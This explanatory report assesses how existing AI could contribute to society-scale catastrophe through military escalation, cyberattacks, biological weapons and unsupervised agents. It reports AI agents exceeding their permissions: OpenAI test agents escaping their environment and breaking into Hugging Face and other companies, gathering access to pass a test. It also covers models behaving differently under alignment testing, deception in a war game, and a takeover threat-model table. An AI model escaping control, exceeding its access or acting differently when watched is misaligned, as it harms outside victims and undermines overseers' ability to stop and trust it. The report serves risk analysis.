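Real false alarms have come close to this kind of test. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighter planes took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes.

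On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Its sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Relations were already tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board less than four weeks earlier. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that an American first strike would use far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars showed no missiles.

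It is uncertain how close the 1983 alarm came to causing a war. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Soviet leaders would have acted without confirmation from radar. But in both cases, people had a second source of information and enough time to consult it.

AI could make warning systems better or worse. A model that had learned to recognise sunlight on clouds might have prevented the 1983 alarm. But nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so developers have to train and test such a model on simulated ones. Software that merges satellite and radar data into a single score could also prevent operators from comparing the two sources, as Petrov did. The operator would see a score indicating high confidence without knowing that the sources disagreed.

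### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false and came from a chatbot's mistake. CNN revealed the incident in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

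An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used the chatbot to examine information about the ship's cargo list, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which recounts CNN's story. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that commanders are used to treating documents in this format as reliable, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect that the central claim came from a chatbot.

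Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely and found the error. Four unnamed sources told CNN that the military had moved towards intercepting the ship, and one source said the report had "almost started a war". Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air.

None of this has been officially confirmed. The Pentagon and the command in Hawaii that supplied the cargo information did not respond to CNN's request for comment. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The claim that war was close is one source's opinion.

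A very similar mistake happened without AI. In 1993 American intelligence agencies wrongly believed that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks. China eventually agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia, which found no such chemicals. China was furious, but there was no fighting.

Even a violent clash at sea in 2026 might not have led to war. When an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan in 2001, the Chinese pilot died and China held the 24 Americans aboard the spy plane for 11 days, until diplomats negotiated their release. But a boarding in 2026 would have taken place during a war in the region, and nobody knows how the ship's crew or the Chinese government would have responded.

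The incident is therefore much better evidence that an AI error can pass through several stages of a military decision than that such an error would start a war. People caught the mistake, but only when aircraft were already flying. The public also cannot know how many similar errors officials caught earlier or never noticed.

### AI in current wars

The best-known reports of AI choosing targets come from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database that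 helps analysts, and said that analysts must check each target independently.

If Abraham's figures are right, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, at roughly 20 seconds each. At half an hour each, the review would have taken 18,500 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. An error rate of 10 percent would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The number of them Israel attacked is unknown. Officers, not a classifier, also decided how many civilian deaths to accept in each strike.

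AI's main battlefield use in Ukraine is guiding drones. A pilot usually chooses the target, and software steers the drone over the last stretch, so it can still hit if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS (2025) reported that this could raise the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Both armies use huge numbers of drones, which by many estimates now cause most of the casualties at the front. But most of those drones still depend on a human pilot, so not all of these casualties can be attributed to AI.

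The United States used AI on a large scale against Iran in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications to locate enemy positions. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with software generating hundreds of sets of strike coordinates, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Military Times. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures don't show how carefully officers checked each target, since armies prepare many targets before a war begins.

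An American missile strike hit an Iranian school in late February. It reportedly killed between 150 and 200 people, most of them children. Many critics blamed AI at first, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others familiar with the campaign who held people responsible.

Later reports support them. CNN reported preliminary findings that the coordinates came from old intelligence that didn't show the school. Investigators also found that the military had missed an analyst's note and that its computer systems did not exchange information, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in their databases that information on some targets was badly out of date (relayed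 by Libnanews, 2026).

AI's role in the school strike remains unclear. Faster targeting may have left less time to notice that the data was old, but the commanders who bypassed the warnings were not deferring to a machine. They approved the strikes despite having correct information about the risk, so having a human make the final decision does not guarantee that it is made carefully.

### Deadlier wars and wider wars

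AI may have added to the deaths in the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, but it did not start them. Hamas attacked Israel, Russia invaded Ukraine, and the moderator in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War* says President Trump launched the war in Iran.

By making a war deadlier, AI would cause a society-scale catastrophe only if the war were already enormous. If AI had doubled the death toll in Gaza to its present 70,000, which nobody has shown, it would have caused about 35,000 deaths. An AI error that started or widened a war between major powers could cause far more.

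A war could widen if an army mistakenly attacked a neutral country's ship or an ally's soldiers. Speed could also widen a war, because a commander who expects the enemy to strike within minutes has less time to ask whether an incident was an accident. Public anger or a cyberattack might add to the pressure.

AI could also make a country fear for its nuclear weapons. States hide missiles on lorries and submarines so that some would survive a first strike. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation warn that leaders might be more willing to launch early if they believed a rival's software could find these hidden weapons, whether or not it actually could.

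Better information can also prevent wars. A government that can see its rival's troops staying in their barracks has less reason to attack first. Nobody has measured whether AI has made war between major powers more or less likely overall. The ship incident is the most direct evidence of the danger, and the rest comes largely from simulations.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see whether they escalate a conflict. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early experiment, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) used more recent models and staged nuclear crises between two rival powers.

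| | 2024 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat, GPT-4-Base | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Players | Eight countries, all run by one model | Two nuclear powers |
| Length | 14 turns | Up to 40 turns |
| Runs | 150 | 21 |
| Options | 27 actions, from talks to nuclear attack | 30, from surrender to all-out nuclear war |
| Nuclear use | 0–0.21 percent of actions; about 7 percent for GPT-4-Base | In 20 of 21 games |

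The figures in the last row aren't directly comparable, because one experiment counted actions and the other counted games. Nuclear actions made up only 0.21 percent of GPT-3.5's actions, but it took nearly 600 actions in a typical run, so it averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per run in a scenario that began peacefully.

Rivera and colleagues ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios: one without an initial conflict, one after an invasion and one after a cyberattack. They gave every action a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack, and added up each country's scores every turn. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10 to 26. No model de-escalated to a statistically significant degree in any scenario, and in some runs the score jumped by more than 50 percent in a single turn. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base,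 which had no safety training and was not a commercial product, used them far more often than the others.

Payne gave the models more opportunity to plan and deceive. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced what it would do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The more aggressive side generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and only the country that took the action knew the escalation was an accident.

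At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. The exception was a game in which GPT-5.2 played against itself. In 76 percent of the games, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, meaning one on the rival's homeland. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. According to the main text, Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two wars by escalating less extreme choices that GPT-5.2 had made. Some of the paper's footnotes, however, describe those two wars as GPT-5.2's own decisions.

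GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minor concession to complete surrender. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

### From a game to real advice

Some of this aggression came from the rules. In Payne's game, a model that backed down usually lost territory, and a model that was behind on territory at the deadline lost the game. The briefing described one leader as dramatic and risk-tolerant, and some scenarios warned that an opportunity might never return. Real leaders also have to think about dead citizens, angry allies and their own survival. Twenty-one games are too few to estimate rates precisely, and newer models have replaced all three that played.

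It is more useful to compare language models in war games with human players than with perfect restraint. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts and several language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on much, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed considerably when the scenario did.

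Small changes also affect results in other tests. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed a model's decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several of the nine models it tested refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same choice was presented as a move in a board game. Models may also respond differently when they are being tested, as *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) found. Reassuring simulation results are therefore no more dependable than alarming ones.

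Questions about a real conflict are closer to what an official might ask. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models on the Middle East conflict as it unfolded, giving them only the information available at each point. The models often reasoned well about military positions and supplies but were less reliable on politics involving many parties. At first they predicted that the fighting would be contained quickly, but their later predictions changed. An official who relied on the early answers might have underestimated how far the war would spread, though many human analysts make the same mistake.

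Leaders can also reject advice. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the heads of the American armed forces urged President Kennedy to bomb Cuba, but he chose a naval blockade instead. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials may come to rely on a model so heavily that they carry out its proposals with little thought. Research on automation bias makes this plausible, but neither experiment included an official who received the advice.

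The simulations and the ship incident also concern different steps of a military decision. In the simulations, models receive the facts and choose what to do. In the ship incident, a chatbot got a fact wrong, and people then based an otherwise reasonable plan on it. A model that never escalates in war games could still make that mistake.

### Keeping an error from becoming a war

Governments have gone furthest in promising human control over nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made such a commitment in 2022, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These promises are a valuable safeguard against a machine launching missiles by itself, but they do less against false information, because a president who controls the launch can still believe a mistaken report. If the report were of a missile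 from Russia, the president would have less than half an hour to judge it, since the missile would take about half an hour to reach the United States and detection and warning would take part of that time.

Intelligence reports could label the claims that came from AI and show what evidence supports them, which might have exposed the error about the ship sooner. Officials familiar with the systems told CNN that the US government has no single standard for checking information produced by AI, Hindustan Times reports. A Pentagon strategy from January 2026 aims to make AI tools available to about 3 million military and civilian staff, according to Ynetnews.

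Rivals can also ask each other what is happening. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. But a line only helps if someone answers it and passes on the message. In 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the warning never reached the radar crews, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated for the first known time in a crisis. In February 2023 China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

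The ship incident has led to calls for closer contact. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, quotes Chinese analysts in *Global Times*, a newspaper run by the Chinese Communist Party. One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University, said AI becomes dangerous when armies put speed before verification. The newspaper has an interest in embarrassing the United States, but Shen's point applies equally to China's armed forces.

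Governments have discussed rules on autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva for more than a decade without concluding a treaty. In November 2026 they agreed to begin drafting a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

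Even a strong treaty would cover only part of the danger, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. A chatbot that helps write an intelligence report is not a weapon, and software that recommends a target for an officer to approve would probably fall outside the rules too.

Rules for AI advisers would be hard to enforce. An inspector can count missiles, but nobody has a method for verifying that a model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out. Even if someone developed one, a government could use a software update to replace the model after the inspectors left.

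## Cyberattacks, biological weapons and agents acting without permission

Starting a war takes a government, but a few people, or a program that nobody is watching, could do sudden harm by breaking into the computers that run essential services or by releasing a disease. AI has already helped people break into computers. A pathogen could kill far more people, but it is much less clear how much AI could help someone make one.

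### Finding flaws faster than people repair them

Most computer break-ins depend on a flaw in software. Once someone finds the flaw, the software's maker has to write a correction, called a patch, and every user has to install it. AI has made flaws much easier to find and patches faster to write, but systems can still go unpatched for a long time. A hospital has to choose a night when it can switch off a scanner to install the patch, and a water company may rely on a controller whose maker closed years ago, so there may be no one to write a patch.

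Suppose a widely used set of programs contains 3,000 serious flaws. AI finds 300 a month, and organisations repair 200. The backlog of known flaws grows by 100 a month and peaks at 1,000 after ten months, when AI has found them all. Organisations clear the backlog five months later, and the programs are then safer than at the start. These numbers are invented, and new code would bring new flaws. But faster discovery could plausibly cause a dangerous year or two and still leave defenders better off.

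The dangerous period may have begun. The newsletter Big Technology reported that security workers called October 2026 "Black October" because AI was exposing flaws faster than many workers could patch them. It gives no count of the flaws, so the size of the surge is uncertain.

In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 others had warned of something similar. Their open letter said that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, which could hit hospitals and water treatment plants, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports. Some signatories sell security products and gain from alarm. But OpenAI also restricted its own product. In September, it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and it initially limited the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according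 to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 targets. The model carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation, according to State of AI. If people did only the remaining 10 to 20 percent, the same staff could attack five to ten times as many targets.

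Big Technology lists several cases from 2026. A 26-year-old allegedly hacked multiple South Korean banks with Claude Code and a Chinese open-source tool. One group used models from three companies to attack more than 400 financial targets in Latin America and obtained passwords. Another group targeted government institutions and chemical manufacturers before it was caught.

None of these attacks brought down a major institution. Thieves and spies usually want their victims to keep operating, since a collapsed bank has nothing left to steal. Break-ins could therefore increase greatly without causing many deaths. Sabotage is meant to cause damage, but the groups best able to carry it out belong to states, which risk retaliation.

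### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps passwords and payments secret online and proves that a software update comes from its real maker. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so organisations have to replace the method, which takes much longer than patching one company's code.

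The two companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They told the US government first and are withholding their methods. Newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) used stronger language, describing a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. The two descriptions are compatible if the danger is serious but some way off. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the NSA also asked the companies to suspend the research. The companies replied in their statement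 that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

AI has progressed quickly in this field. The attacks published in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) affected a proposed signature scheme and a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher, but no system in use.

The December discoveries came from unreleased models, which do not count as existing AI here. But anyone who learns of a mathematical weakness might be able to exploit it without the model that found it. The companies' secrecy gives time to change standards, but old equipment that nobody updates will stay exposed even after the standards change.

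### From a break-in to mass death

Past outages give some idea of how many people die when essential services stop.

| Event | People affected | Duration | Deaths | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout in New York City, 2003 | 8 million | 1–2 days | about 90 | 11 |
| Cyberattack on Ukraine's grid, 2015 | 225,000 customers | up to 6 hours | none known | – |
| Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, 2017 | 3.3 million | months | 2,975 | 900 |
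| Winter blackouts in Texas, 2021 | over 10 million | days | 246 | under 25 |

Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated the New York deaths, and George Washington University estimated those in Puerto Rico. The Texas figure is the state's count, and some estimates are much higher. Hackers caused only the Ukrainian outage, and engineers restored power there by operating switches manually.

At the Texan death rate, a blackout would have to affect 40 billion people, about five times the world's population, to kill a million. At the Puerto Rican rate, it would have to leave about 1.1 billion people without power for months. Even the Puerto Rican rate overstates how deadly a cyberattack could be, because the hurricane also wrecked roads, homes and water supplies.

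The death rate could climb steeply if a whole country lost power at once, with no neighbouring region able to send food, fuel or generators. In 2008 the chairman of an American commission on electromagnetic attack told Congress that a novel's figure, nine in ten Americans dead within a year of such a collapse, was in the right range. Nobody has data on an outage that long and wide. The closest test is Ukraine, which has suffered badly but kept its hospitals and railways running since Russia began bombing its power stations in 2022.

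Hospitals are more fragile than a power grid because patients can die within minutes. Hannah Neprash and colleagues estimated that ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays, killed between 42 and 67 American patients on the Medicare insurance scheme from 2016 to 2021. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, but researchers found no detectable rise in deaths. Staff postponed operations and sent patients elsewhere, which would not have worked if every hospital had failed for a month.

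Payments can fail for longer without killing anyone. In 1970, a dispute closed Ireland's main banks for more than six months. People passed cheques to one another, and shopkeepers and publicans judged whose cheques were good. Customers who pay by phone and carry no cash would find that harder today.

An intrusion would therefore need to last for months, affect many countries, damage equipment that takes a long time to replace, and withstand every attempt at repair. Existing AI makes it easier to break in, but there is much less evidence that it can keep essential services down when engineers can disconnect a network and work by hand. A cyberattack is more likely to add to mass death during a war, when repair crews are under fire and hospitals are already full.

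### What a biological attack requires

In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), several specialists who spoke to the press about AI and biology pointed to this attack and fear that AI could make similar ones easier. The cult had money and trained scientists, but its earlier attempts to use biological weapons had failed.

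A biological attack requires knowledge, materials, laboratory skill, production and release. Failure at any stage prevents it. AI mostly supplies knowledge. It can advise on the other stages, but it cannot provide a pathogen, handle fragile cells or keep the attacker from falling ill.

If an attacker has a 30 percent chance of succeeding at each of five stages, the chance of getting through all five is about 0.24 percent. If AI raises the chance of having the right knowledge to 90 percent and changes nothing else, the overall chance triples to about 0.73 percent. Even perfect knowledge would raise it only to 0.81 percent. These starting figures are invented, but in general, help with one stage cannot remove the difficulty of the rest. AI would make a bigger difference if it also taught laboratory skill.

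### Tests of how much AI helps

AI models have outperformed specialists in written tests since 2025. In the Virology Capabilities Test, researchers asked what had gone wrong in difficult laboratory experiments. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1 percent in their own areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent, as TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported. By May 2026 the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

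In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could use this ability. In the study, 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments worked on problems on a computer, some with AI and some with only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores.

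The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so users were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90 percent of participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, but none of them had to do any laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters off. For eight weeks, the participants worked with a harmless virus on tasks that resemble the steps of making one. They received safety training but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed.

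Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. Its confidence interval runs from a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate, so the trial does not rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of success.

The partial results lean towards a small benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. If AI raised a real attacker's overall chance of success by the same factor,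 it would account for (1.4 − 1) ÷ 1.4, or 29 percent, of the risk. At the top of the range the share would be 62 percent, and at the bottom AI would make success less likely.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Lack of manual skill was only part of the problem, because the models also frequently gave incorrect advice. The research groups SecureBio and RAND found this when they later examined the participants' conversations, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Better models could correct the advice even if users' manual skills didn't improve. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its null result is a weak guide to what the considerably stronger models available in December 2026 can do.

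Most of the evidence on trained biologists comes from demonstrations and suspicious requests. According to Hindustan Times, two RAND scientists showed in December 2025 that commercial models could help with a difficult stage of making a virus. Big Technology cites an Anthropic report about a scientist who used Claude to plan research that could make bird flu more transmissible. Experts need less help than novices, but they also fail at fewer of the other stages, so a small improvement could matter more for them.

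Specialised models trained on genetic data may become more dangerous than chatbots. Some can already design genomes for viable viruses that have never existed in nature. Drew Endy, a biologist at Stanford, considers the effect of chatbots such as Claude on present risk "relatively limited", according to enikos.gr's *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays a *New York Times* analysis. But Jason Hausenloy, one of Zhang's co-authors, told The Irish Times that a "societal-scale bioweapon incident" was possible within a year. No trial so far supports such a short timetable, though the trials lag behind the models.

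### The scale of a pandemic

Natural diseases show how much harm a successful biological attack could do. Smallpox killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. The 1918 influenza killed about 50 million people worldwide, with estimates ranging from 17 to 100 million. The World Health Organization attributes 14.9 million excess deaths to the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and 2021, even though the first vaccines arrived within a year.

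A new disease could kill millions without being unusually deadly. If it infected one person in ten worldwide and killed one in 200 of those, it would cause about four million deaths. Infections multiply as they spread, unlike the harm from most other routes to catastrophe. COVID-19 killed millions even though governments tried hard to stop it.

Few biological agents could cause a society-scale catastrophe, because most do not spread well between people. The anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001, for example, killed five people. An attacker who used a contagious disease would endanger their own family and followers, which deters groups that hope to gain something from an attack.

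### Open-weight models

A company that runs a closed model can watch for dangerous requests, ban users and strengthen its filters after a mistake. A developer can do none of this once people have downloaded its open-weight model. Users also retrain open-weight models so that they stop refusing harmful requests. Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette that about 15,000 such retrained models are available on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models.

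Casper puts open models about six months behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026, estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published in December, calculated a gap of about three months in general ability. If these gaps hold, open models could match the closed models of December 2026 by the middle of 2027. That would not be a new breakthrough, but it could make abilities that companies now guard available without supervision.

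Defenders benefit from open models too. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company's staff asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the material looked like hacking, so the staff finished the work with an open model on their own computers (*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026). Defenders gain less from having the same access as attackers in biology, because a laboratory that designs a vaccine with AI still has to test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it.

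### The Belfer Center's study of terrorism

In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published a study of how a major AI-enabled terrorist attack might happen. Casper and his co-authors wrote it as a pre-mortem, which starts from an imagined disaster and works backwards to its causes. They define a major attack by the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's law.

They think the attacker would probably use an open-weight model or a poorly protected closed one. Casper says there are credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". He is more confident about hacking than about biology, where less research is public and no major incident has occurred.

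The advice is mostly for AI companies. They should limit what their models can do in dangerous fields, partly by leaving hazardous research out of the training data, even though this makes the models less useful to legitimate virologists. They should also monitor conversations and users, and train models thoroughly to refuse harmful requests. Casper thinks these measures work well together on a closed model, while developers of open models have fewer reliable options.

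His confidence in closed models looks too high given current practice. On 18 November the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, in Homeland Security News Wire, cites this finding and also draws on interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram, who described using leading chatbots since 2023 to improve weapons and tactics and to learn from failed attacks.

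None of those cases caused catastrophic casualties. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", which fits Boko Haram's experience. An attack above the Belfer Center's threshold is plausible with existing AI, and a cyberattack could cross it by doing $1 billion in damage without killing anyone. But that threshold is far below society scale, and only the biological part of the study concerns a weapon that could cause a catastrophe on that scale without a war.

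### Agents that broke into other companies

In some of the most widely reported break-ins of 2026, nobody chose the target. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, OpenAI models undergoing security tests with reduced safeguards got out of their isolated environment and into systems at Hugging Face and elsewhere. The first intrusion at an outside company was on 9 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, and the company disclosed its part on 21 July.

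About 700 agents took part in the OpenAI incident, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) reports that they breached four platforms besides Hugging Face. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own, in which the models had internet access from the start, by design or by mistake. The Harvard Gazette puts the year's total for four companies at hundreds of breached systems, far more than OpenAI described in its statement about its own incident.

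The agents were looking for ways to pass a test. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in *Breakthrough Journal*, sees little evidence that they acted of their own volition, but adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. The danger should be judged by the damage an agent can do. If an agent shuts down a hospital's computers while trying to finish a task, patients suffer the same harm whatever went on inside the model.

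OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". The model mainly responsible was for internal use only, so it falls outside the definition of existing AI. However, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took some of the data. Ordinary users do not run hundreds of agents with safeguards removed, but a careless company or a criminal group could do so with an open-weight model.

### Whether current systems could escape human control

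The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published five months before the OpenAI incident, judged that current systems lacked the abilities to pose a full risk of loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, according to AI Governance Tracker (2026). More than 100 experts worked on the report, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led the writing. It is part of a series requested by the governments that attended the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park.

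Baum (2024) had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*. He listed six abilities that AI might need to take over the world, along with goals that would lead it to do so with catastrophic results, and compared each with the models of the time, though much has changed since.

| Requirement | Baum's assessment in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
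|---|---|---|
| Improving its own abilities | Only in narrow areas | Ruled out here by assumption, apart from running more copies |
| Strategy | Poor at basic planning | Agents divided up work and pursued an aim for days |
| Manipulating people | Some ability | Chatbots shift political opinions in experiments |
| Hacking | A tool for human hackers | Agents broke into several companies without direction |
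| Inventing technology | A tool for human scientists | Models find weaknesses in cryptography and design viruses, with people running the projects |
| Economic production | Limited | Wider use, but people still do most physical work |
| Dangerous goals | Unclear | Agents broke rules and gathered access to pass a test |

In 2024 Baum wrote that models would need further abilities before they could carry out cyber operations on their own, and they now have those abilities. His argument that models could barely plan is also much weaker now.

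The conclusion about takeover still stands, because people were able to stop the agents. OpenAI began shutting down the tests on the day of the alert, which it could do because the agents were running on its own computers. Agents that had spread to other people's machines would be harder to stop, but they would still depend on electricity, chips and repairs that people provide. Analysts who spoke to ABC News disagreed sharply about how likely a takeover is, and much of that dispute concerns future AI that improves itself.

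A smaller loss of control has already happened, when OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies for ten days without anyone at OpenAI realising it. Later events have not overturned the report's judgement about a "full" loss of control, but they make it much less reassuring about accidents. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology warned in ABC News that vague instructions might next time lead a swarm of agents to attack hospitals.

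### How the three routes compare

The route with the best evidence is not the one that could kill the most people.

| Route | Evidence that existing AI contributes | Possible scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Strongest: states and criminals already use it | Second: probably thousands of deaths outside a war, more if outages last for months |
| Agents acting without permission | Second: companies have confirmed break-ins, mostly in tests with safeguards removed | Third: similar means to a cyberattack, but no deliberate effort to kill |
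| Biological weapons | Weakest: large gains on paper, no clear gain in the laboratory | Largest: millions or tens of millions of deaths |

The ranking by scale is based on AI's current abilities. If future systems could resist being switched off and maintain themselves without people, agents would rank first, because the harm could then include extinction.

Of these routes, biological weapons are the only one where a single successful attack using existing AI could kill a million people in peacetime. The evidence on them is also the most out of date. Repeating the laboratory trial with the models of December 2026, and with enough participants to detect a doubling of the success rate, would do more to establish how great the danger is than another count of software flaws.

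## Many institutions relying on the same few systems

A hospital whose computers fail can send ambulances to the next hospital, and a shopper whose bank is offline can pay with another bank's card. These failures do limited harm because other institutions nearby still work. If they all depend on the same software, one mistake in it can stop all of them on the same day, even without an attack. Simultaneous failure from a shared cause is called correlated failure.

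### How a shared fault stays hidden

Suppose ten institutions in a city each fail on 1 percent of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on a given day is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰. Now suppose one tenth of each institution's failures come from a fault in an AI model they all use. The shared fault stops all ten on 0.1 percent of days, or 1 day in 1,000.

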